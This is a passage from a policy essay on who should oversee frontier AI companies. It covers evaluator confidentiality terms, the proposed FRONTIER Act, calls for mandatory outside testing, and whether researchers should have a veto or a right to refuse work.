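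Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee can therefore point an evaluator towards a problem, but the company can keep the employee's own account out of the report.

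A law could stop companies from choosing their own terms. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make frontier developers submit to independent review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the act's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The wider package would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, so one legislature can undo protections that another has passed.

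If outside evaluators can only publish their findings, the company still decides what to do about them. Earlier in 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under that system, a company would need an outsider's approval even if it had replaced all its researchers, much as the government needs the weapons laboratories to vouch for its warheads.

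### Should staff have a veto?

Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon or a surveillance system, but not the staff of an AI company. Researchers may also be wrong, because they know how a model behaves but usually know less than officials about an enemy's plans or an army's needs. They also have their own interests. Staff who own shares might veto a pause that would lower the shares' value, and Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence used their standing in 1957 to argue against a nuclear test ban. Anyone who proposes a staff veto has to explain why staff should have it even when they use it badly.

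*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examined 25 collective actions in the American AI industry between 2010 and 2020, ten of which opposed specific contracts. Workers claimed a say on three grounds: the systems governed them, they knew the systems closely, and they should control what their labour produced. The first ground is strong for a driver whose work an algorithm controls, but it gives a well-paid researcher no better claim than any other citizen. Close knowledge is a good reason to listen to staff about whether a system will work safely, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a war is justified. The claim to control one's own labour fits researchers best, though it supports a right to stop working more clearly than a right to decide what an employer does with work it has paid for.

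A right to refuse one's own labour is therefore easier to defend than a veto over policy. A government may have the right to order a weapon without having the right to make a particular person build it. President Truman got the hydrogen bomb he ordered even though most established physicists stayed away from the project.

The distinction between refusal and a veto is less clear when nobody can replace the people who refuse. If only a hundred researchers can build a system and all of them decline, the government cannot get it, just as if they held a veto. The defence of refusal is therefore most convincing when refusing has little effect. Even so, the government can respond to a refusal by trying to persuade the researchers, offering them more or training others, whereas a formal veto would block the project even if the government had willing staff. This makes a refusal easier to undo than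 a veto if the researchers are mistaken.

The democratic objection is also weaker when staff try to influence a company. Neither the Google executives who chose to sign the Pentagon contract in 2026 nor the employees who objected to it were elected. If Google had refused, the government could have bought from someone else or asked Congress for a law. Staff who press a company to turn down a contract need no more justification than shareholders who press it to accept. Staff would need a much stronger justification for a power to block work that the law required the company to do.

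Whistleblower protection and outside evaluation largely avoid the objection, because they give information to the officials and voters who are entitled to decide. An ethics body with a veto would be easier to justify if an elected legislature created it, as Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but a later legislature can take that authority away.
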